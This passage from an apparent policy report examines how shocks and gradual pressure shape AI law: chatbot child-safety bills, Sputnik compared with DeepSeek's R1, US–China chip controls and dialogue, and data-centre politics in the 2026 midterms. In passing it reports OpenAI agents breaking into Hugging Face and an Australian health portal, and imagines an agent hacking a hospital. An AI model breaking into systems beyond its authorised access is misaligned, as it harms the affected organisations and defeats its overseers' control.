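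Failed bills are also easy to overlook. California's stricter bill, the Kansas and Ohio measures and every federal chatbot bill had sympathetic victims behind them too. A fair success rate would have to count them all, and nobody has published such a count.

AI-generated nude images have triggered policy change more reliably than the chatbot deaths. Hardly any large company will defend an app made to undress people in photos, and most of the conduct was already illegal or close to it. Companion chatbots, however, are legal and have millions of willing users. Rules to keep children away from them also affect adult users, which has made age checks the hardest part of the federal bills.

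### Age checks, privacy and free speech

To exclude children, companies have to check users' ages, and under the GUARD Act they could not rely on a birth date that the user types in. They could check a government identity document, or use information that a bank, an app store or the device's operating system already holds. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes a broader version of the bill, in which every user of any chatbot would need an account and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the owners proved their age. The committee's amendment removed most chatbots from that requirement.

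The privacy objection is that an identity check could connect people's names to what they tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and beliefs. The bill would limit what companies may collect and how long they may keep it, but even minimal records can leak. Senator Alex Padilla of California voted for the bill but said he had concerns about data security. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the narrower bill has unclear definitions and still threatens privacy and free expression. If those definitions treat a friendly ordinary assistant as a companion, narrowing the bill achieves little.

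In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The ruling helps supporters of the GUARD Act, but it concerned material that states could already keep from minors, and most of what a companion chatbot writes is lawful for a 16-year-old to read. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, expects the issue to end up in court whatever legislators do.

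Legislators can avoid universal age checks by applying a law only when the company knows that a user is a minor. Hawaii's chatbot bill, for example, requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", while Arizona's covers only minors who hold an account. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that safety advocates call this a loophole, since a company that suspects a user is a child could avoid asking. Legislators still have to choose between protecting more children and letting adults use a chatbot without identifying themselves. Parental controls avoid part of the problem, but they help least when a child has hidden the conversations or has no attentive parent.

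Free speech is an obstacle to bans on image tools too. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) condemns both the apps and Grok's conduct but argues that the law is badly drafted and so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. The law passed easily because its target was so unpopular, but if the court finds it unconstitutional, it will have protected nobody.

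### Does child safety displace rules on frontier models?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks see these laws as a distraction. Committees have limited time, and a legislator who has voted for a chatbot bill can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI. Congress could also pass a weak child-safety law as part of a deal to preempt state laws, which would prevent states from passing stronger ones. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called such a deal a "nonstarter" in Axios' *AI+ Government*.

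The little evidence on whether child safety takes committee time from other AI bills is mixed. In July 2026 Cruz postponed his committee's vote on AI bills and turned to children's online safety, but he did so because senators could not agree on the AI bills, not to make room for child safety. California offers stronger evidence that child safety does not displace other AI legislation, since Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, two weeks before SB 243. Several senators also work on both subjects. Hawley and Chris Murphy sponsored the GUARD Act and then the bill on liability for AI agents, and Mark Warner, another GUARD Act sponsor, wrote the bill on testing frontier models.

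Google's proposals suggest that companies do not treat chatbot rules and frontier rules as a simple exchange either. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* describes a plan that would give the most advanced models a special regulator and leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. Under that plan, chatbot rules might lose out to frontier rules.

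Supporters of child-safety laws reply that these laws create powers that frontier regulation will need. Their argument is most convincing for liability. If courts decide that a chatbot is a product and that its maker must take reasonable care, a company whose AI agent hacks a hospital will find it harder to argue that nobody is responsible. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal records, which is how a dispute over 377 flagged messages could reach a court. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* would go further by writing product liability into law for users of every age.

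The reply also applies to enforcement, to some extent. State attorneys general who have investigated chatbots under consumer-protection law used the same kind of law against OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. In Europe, the ban gives the Commission's AI Office practice in handling complaints about AI systems before it has to deal with a more dangerous system.

Child-safety laws help least with audits of frontier models. SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report on how they respond to talk of suicide, and the GUARD Act is mostly about users' ages. Neither would give outside experts access to unreleased models or train regulators to measure those models' hacking ability, so a state could fully enforce both and still have no one able to judge whether a frontier model is safe to train.

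## A foreign rival's sudden advance in AI

A foreign capability jump is a sudden and publicly visible advance in AI by a rival country or its companies. It is likely to lead to spending, secrecy and trade controls well before it leads to safety rules, because legislators tend to respond to a rival's breakthrough by asking how to catch up. After a child's death or a cyberattack, they usually ask how to make a technology safer.

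### Sputnik

A foreign rival's sudden advance in AI is usually compared to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Its radio signal was easy to pick up from the ground. The satellite was harmless, but *Eisenhower for Our Time* explains that Americans worried mostly about the rocket, because one that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soviet warheads were still too large for the rocket's nose cone, and its guidance was poor.

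The launch of Sputnik should not have been a great surprise. Both countries had promised to launch satellites during an international geophysical research programme. Begley writes in *The Real Sputnik Story* that the Soviets had announced plans to go into space at least 20 times since 1951. The morning after the launch, a Newsweek reporter in Boston described "massive" public indifference.

Historians disagree about how Americans reacted to the launch. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most never panicked and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* also describes mixed reactions in newspapers and magazines, including some support for President Eisenhower. But NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* calls his failure to appreciate the launch's psychological effect his greatest error in the affair. His popularity fell from 79 per cent in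 January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, although a weak economy and the conflict over school desegregation in Little Rock contributed. Two of his loudest critics, Senators Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington, were leading candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960.

Much of what people credit to Sputnik had begun earlier.

| What followed | Size or date | What existed before the launch |
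|---|---|---|
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | Years of failed bills on school aid, and a new plan for mathematics and science |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) budget | More than doubled to $134 million from July 1958 | Funding had already more than doubled in the 1957 fiscal year, from $16 million to $39 million |
| Defence budget | Up by about $2 billion | Missile spending had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957 |
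| NASA, the civilian space agency | 1958 | An aeronautics agency and separate military rocket programmes |

The NSF's history wall attributes the agency's larger budget to the national self-examination that Sputnik caused. Sputnik probably does explain the size of the 1958 increase, but the budget had already doubled before the launch, which shows that Congress was willing to spend more on science.

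The education act is the best-documented case. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled that bills to pay for school buildings and teachers' salaries kept passing the Senate and failing in the House, where opponents used fears about communism, race and religion against them. Soon after the launch, he sent the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, a memo suggesting that Sputnik gave them their opportunity. McClure says in an interview, *The National Defense Education Act* (Senate Historical Office, 1983), that he invented the act's "God-awful title" because nobody could attack a defence measure. The committee then called famous scientists as witnesses, including Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb.

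Congress changed the bill before it became law. Its House sponsor steered the debate towards whether students should receive scholarships or loans. The House rejected scholarships, and the rest of the bill passed easily. A Republican committee aide also got a loyalty oath added for recipients of the money, and universities spent years fighting it. Still, federal aid to higher education was almost 14 times as large in 1960 as in 1958.

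McClure was proud of his part and may have exaggerated it. Marion Folsom, Eisenhower's secretary for education, remembered that the administration had decided before Sputnik's launch to shift its education programme towards mathematics and science. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that the familiar story, which starts with Sputnik, has overshadowed this earlier work. Without Sputnik, Congress would probably have received a similar but smaller bill in 1958, and the House might well have blocked it again.

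International rules took much longer than spending. Governments did not agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit until the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The norm that satellites may pass over other countries emerged quickly, though by accident, when no government protested Sputnik's flights over its territory. This made it easier for the United States to fly spy satellites later.

### DeepSeek's R1

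The closest AI has come to Sputnik was on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free and published an account of how it had trained the model. The company had reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of the model it built R1 from. That figure left out the cost of staff, earlier experiments and buying the chips, but many people repeated it as the price of matching OpenAI.

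A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company. Investors worried that Nvidia might sell less if good models needed fewer chips. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

The official response to R1 was modest, and people sometimes credit R1 with policies it cannot have caused. The companies behind Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on US data centres, announced it on 21 January after months of preparation. Trump signed his order on American AI dominance on 23 January, four days before the market fell. The Biden administration had issued its worldwide limits on chip exports a week before R1's release, and Trump dropped them in May.

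Other measures were more plausibly responses to DeepSeek's R1 model. Two days after the market fell, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research with China, but it did not pass. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over data protection, while Australia, Taiwan and several US states banned it from government devices. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products from its systems. The US government had also restricted Nvidia's sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, in April 2025. R1 was one argument for the restriction, but a trade war with China was also escalating that month. The government reversed the decision that summer, and in December it approved sales of a better chip, the H200.

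R1 did not lead to anything on Sputnik's scale, partly because outsiders could examine it. Within days, researchers had downloaded it and found that it was excellent but not clearly better than the American models. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that the public in 1957 had little idea how the two space programmes compared and wrongly concluded that the Soviets were far ahead. Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 spy flights that suggested otherwise, but would not reveal them.

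Private money also made a public programme less necessary. American technology companies already planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and kept to those plans after the market fell. R1 also did not demonstrate a weapon. The politics differed too, because the other party controlled Congress under Eisenhower, and Johnson could open hearings within two months. In January 2025 Trump had been in office for a week and his own party controlled both chambers, so nobody with the power to hold hearings had much reason to blame him for the gap.

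### How large the gap is

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index. The Chinese company Xiaomi said that month that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the same index, higher than the other open models Xiaomi compared it with. The gap of almost 12 points is substantial, but nobody can reliably convert it into months.

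Both figures cover models that companies have released or let others test. American companies held back several of their most capable models in 2026, so the real gap could be larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. But a country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models if its companies can buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips.

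People have expected cheap, good models from China since R1, so another one would probably not count as a sudden advance. A model that clearly beat every American one might count, or a frontier model that a Chinese company had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Training one on Chinese chips would suggest that export controls had failed.

Security officials might be most alarmed by the release of an open Chinese model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When officials worried about an American model in June, they could order its developer to restrict it, but they could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. If the seven-month lag still held and applied to hacking, such a model would have been due around November 2026. This very rough estimate suggests that the release may be part of routine progress. Officials who had planned for it might treat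 it as a late indicator of that progress, while much of the public would still be shocked.

### When the jump is American

For most governments, the sudden foreign advance in AI in 2026 came from the United States. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and in June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using two later models.

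China responded in several ways. In May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Xi Jinping and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* cites analysts who expected the two leaders to share worries about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and new bioweapons. But Beijing stopped Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, and Chinese companies ordered few H200s while they worked on domestic alternatives. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give China more influence than a system in which American companies and officials decide who gets a model.

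Although the June restrictions ended before allied governments had much time to respond, they revealed a limit of European law. The EU's AI Act can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it cannot make the US government allow the sale. Europe's main source of influence is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Members of the US Congress want to control ASML's sales too.

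An American advance in AI may affect middle powers mainly through American trade rules. Chinese companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it largely exempted American companies there that meet reporting requirements. A foreign advance can also cause incidents in other countries. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, but Australia had little control over how the American company supervised its agents.

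### Racing

A government that believes a rival is catching up can try to move faster. Bessent argued for this in November 2026, saying American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. His argument is strongest if one country could gain a decisive military or economic advantage from AI, because safety rules at home would not restrain a rival that gained that advantage first.

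Governments may race to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. In November 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel Eisenhower had appointed that spring to study civil defence, reported that the Soviets had probably overtaken the United States in long-range missiles and called for $3–5 billion more in defence spending each year. Eisenhower knew from the U-2 flights that the claim was doubtful. He still accepted about $2 billion he considered unnecessary, because he could not reveal the evidence against the larger request. The defence industry and some scientists had also seen a chance to get more government money. AI companies are in a similar position today, since they know the most about the gap with foreign rivals and can profit from alarm about it.

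A country racing a foreign rival may still adopt some safety measures. Legislators who want to keep American models from Chinese spies may vote for strict security inside AI companies, which would also make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. McClure's renamed education bill is a precedent for presenting a policy as a way to compete with a rival. Audits and pauses in training are much harder to present that way.

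### Restricting

The United States has limited exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022. Supporters argue that the American lead is largest in chips, so limiting exports slows Chinese developers without slowing American ones. A larger lead could also give American companies more time for testing, though the export rules do not require them to use it that way.

Opponents argue that US export controls help China's chip industry. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips built to comply with the controls. This complicates both sides' arguments, because the controls did not stop DeepSeek but stricter ones might have.

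Smugglers also get around the controls. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a suspected smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. China can also retaliate. It has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip rules in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

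### Negotiating

The third option is to agree on limits, or at least on ways to avoid a crisis neither side wants. The two countries had made one small agreement before. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The Americans use "super intelligence" because Trump prefers it to "artificial intelligence". A Chinese ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

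On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

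The incident channel is the most concrete of these plans, but it depends on rules that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Officials cannot warn the other government about an incident they have not heard of, and Washington currently relies largely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. Companies may also be slow to notice them, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face breach.

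The two leaders agreed on the dialogue in May, before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain it, although it may have made an incident channel seem more useful. Mythos came early enough to have contributed, and in May Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to keep such models away from criminals and other groups outside government. Trade also mattered, since the September agreement included tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The link to trade could make the dialogue fragile, because either side could suspend it during a dispute over chips. Supporters can reply that the two countries will most need a channel when relations are bad, because that is when they are most likely to misread an AI accident.

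These talks began without a disaster, unlike the nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He still expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

### The Nvidia–Megaspeed affair

In Lau and colleagues' account, Congress moved towards much stricter chip controls in November 2026, partly because of a scandal, even though China had not released a surprising model. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and investigators suspected Megaspeed of passing restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Jensen Huang admitted an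 affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia then lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, more than it had lost after DeepSeek's release. Trump lobbied the directors, and the board reinstated him after 11 days.

Beijing calls the spying claim a smear, and the attorney general said investigators had not decided whether it was true, according to CNN's account, as cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says it follows the law. The Commerce Department had opened the smuggling inquiry in 2024, long before the scandal.

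The executive branch acted first. On 16 November the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. In Congress, members of both parties demanded three bills that were already available:

- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and the renting of such chips abroad.
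- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.
- The Match Act would press allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, to limit sales of chipmaking equipment.

By 11 November all three were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress had been negotiating for months, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The scandal therefore was not the source of the measures, though it may have saved them. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. It would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

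A smuggling scandal involving the server company Super Micro had also broken in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reported that Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, senators from opposite parties, called for an immediate halt to exports. The Chip Security Act was already pending, but no law followed that spring. By November, however, the defence bill was close to its deadline, and the company that had fought hardest against the restrictions had lost much of its credibility. Democrats had also just won both chambers, partly by opposing the AI industry. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* cites both that victory and the Huang scandal as sources of momentum. The election came five days after the first report on Alice Huang, so it is impossible to measure the effects of the scandal and the election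 separately.

On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed to include all three in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published the text. Eastland reported that the AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation beyond the H200. Lau and colleagues had described an updated version with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so negotiators may have changed the length of the ban.

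Equipment makers won a concession on the Match Act, which would now let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission. An earlier version would have forbidden it. Under the act, American officials would also negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. As Eastland describes them, the three bills would not require safety tests of any American or Chinese model.

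## Pressure without a single event: data centres, state laws and the 2026 elections

Anger about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, spread across the United States in 2026 without any single event to explain it. People objected to higher power bills, pollution, water use and noise. By December dozens of towns had voted for limits, and Congress had passed a law on data centres' energy costs. The year is therefore a good test of whether gradual pressure can change policy. State laws on frontier models are another test, because California, New York and Illinois adopted theirs before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

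### From local disputes to the ballot

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement against data centres to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from an xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Elsewhere, people often complained about the cost. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida found that people nearly always brought up their utility bills and data centres.

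Opinion on data centres changed in about a year, without a disaster to start it. They were "a practical non-issue" as recently as 2025, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). One town's campaign may have encouraged the next, as in Granovetter's threshold model, though nobody seems to have traced the spread closely enough to know.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many people also quote 46 out of 47, which is Ballotpedia's count for the whole of 2026 (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of large industrial projects.

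Most of the measures were not outright bans, and many applied only to projects that draw more than 25 megawatts or paused approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days. At least six places banned construction, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Kansas voters approved a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can lift. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, Ohio had 20 of the measures, and the cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote.

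These results somewhat overstate national opposition, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, presumably where opponents were already organised. But national surveys also find a majority against data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Heavy spending did not prevent the industry's defeats. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

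The dispute also reached state governments. Texas paused approvals for data centres, even though business groups call it a model for fast permits. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

### A permitting law that covers data centres

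The federal government responded with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The act sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews of energy projects and limits when opponents can challenge approvals in court. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that it also requires data centres to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need. According to Crowell & Moring, the act does this by directing the federal energy regulator to write protections for other electricity customers. How much data centres will pay therefore depends on rules the regulator has yet to make.

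The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, while the Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds voted against, according to Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and 11 Republicans against, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

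Most Democrats and many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed the bill. They objected to weaker environmental reviews and the prospect of more gas-fired power plants, some of them for data centres. Oregon's two Democratic senators delayed the final vote to seek amendments, including a ban on data centres on public lands, but Republicans blocked them. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) quotes campaigners who said the AI and oil industries were hurrying to finish before the new Democratic majority arrived. Some Republicans opposed the bill for other reasons, such as Chip Roy of Texas, who disliked the wider federal power to take private land for transmission lines.

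The rule on data-centre costs was already in the bill when its authors unveiled the text in September, after years of talks about permits, so the election cannot have produced it. Public anger earlier in the year may well have persuaded them to include it. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the rule as one of his reasons for voting yes. The election result mostly affected the timing, giving Republicans a reason to finish before January and Democrats who disliked the bill a reason to wait until they could write a better one.

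Voters who wanted fewer data centres therefore got a law that makes the centres pay more but may also let the centres get electricity sooner. Gradual pressure, like a sudden shock, can help pass a law that the people applying the pressure would not have chosen.

### What the exit poll measured

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

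That question combines two subjects, so a voter who feared for her job and another who disliked a data centre planned near his house could both say yes and be counted together. Journalists have made this worse by paraphrasing the question. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the finding as being about "AI data centers", which covers the buildings but not AI models.

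Respondents could also call any number of things a major factor, and they were not asked which way a factor had pushed them. Two other polls from around the election used different questions about data centres and got much lower figures. One is cited by Reason, and the other comes from *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026).

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
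| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3 per cent chose AI data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, just before the election | The importance of limiting data-centre construction | 42 per cent said very important or most important |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in the vote | 56 per cent said crucial or major |

The three results are compatible because many people cared about data centres but very few considered them the most important issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48 per cent of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue for their vote. Reason points out that the two issues overlap, because people who blame data centres for their electricity bills may tell a pollster that they are worried about prices.

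None of this measures support for rules on frontier models, and the reported exit-poll results don't cover safety testing, audits or a power to block a model's release. The August survey is more informative because it asked people to explain their views of data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility costs in 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. CBS News did find that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters tend to oppose local data centres. But a voter can dislike AI and have no view on whether the government should test it, and someone who mainly wants a lower power bill might be content if the company trained the same model in another state.

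It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25. A correlation remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, but it doesn't establish that data centres changed people's votes. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll they were voting to express opposition to him.

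Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult districts were more likely to use such advertisements.

### Frontier laws in three states

No AI disaster preceded the AI laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted in 2025 and 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiations had weakened it. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began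 breaking into Hugging Face and 15 days before the company disclosed the break-in.

The failure of an earlier bill helped California pass SB 53. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and legislators returned with SB 53, a narrower bill that relied mainly on disclosure. This is close to what Kingdon meant by softening. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, which made it harder to argue that no developer could accept it. New York could then borrow from a law that companies already had to follow, so its version required less of them than entirely new rules would have.

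Congress also left states free to pass their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

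Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three states, and a failed bill in Utah suggests that party control mattered. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah had a ready-made proposal with some bipartisan support, but its Republican senators had more reason to listen to a Republican president than Democrats in California or New York did. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. The bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters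 against him, although they may have been voting on other issues.

SB 315 is the least clear example of a law that needed no shock, because the announcement of Mythos and the June directive on Anthropic's models both came before the signing and could have won the bill some support. Both events came too late to help SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The new position in Congress

The House bill closest to these state laws also began before the summer's incidents. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that Baeza Garcia's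 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) says was drawn from that draft. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach only two days earlier, so the breach may explain the attention the bill received but probably explains little of its text.

The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Utah's bill also used. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the duties grow with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. In return, section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk.

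The election changed what Trahan could ask for. On 19 November she published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. He and other House Republicans hope to pass the summer's version before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). They would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats can expect better terms within weeks. As with the permitting bill, Republicans want to act before they lose power, but this time they have less to offer Democrats.

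Democrats have not settled who should write an AI law. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the party's Senate leadership, supported a joint committee of both chambers. The incoming chairs of existing committees have been less enthusiastic. According to WFTV, Ron Wyden wanted to see the details and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. Some future House chairs were lobbying against a similar House panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Schumer kept his post on 1 December without saying whether he supported a new committee. The dispute could take up months, and a new committee would take work away from senators whose support any bill will need.

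In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call for public hearings and a timetable for legislation early in the new Congress. They argue that Schumer's private forums in 2023 contributed to the failure of several bipartisan bills, because neither the press nor the public could follow the case for them. The report from those forums mentioned data centres once.

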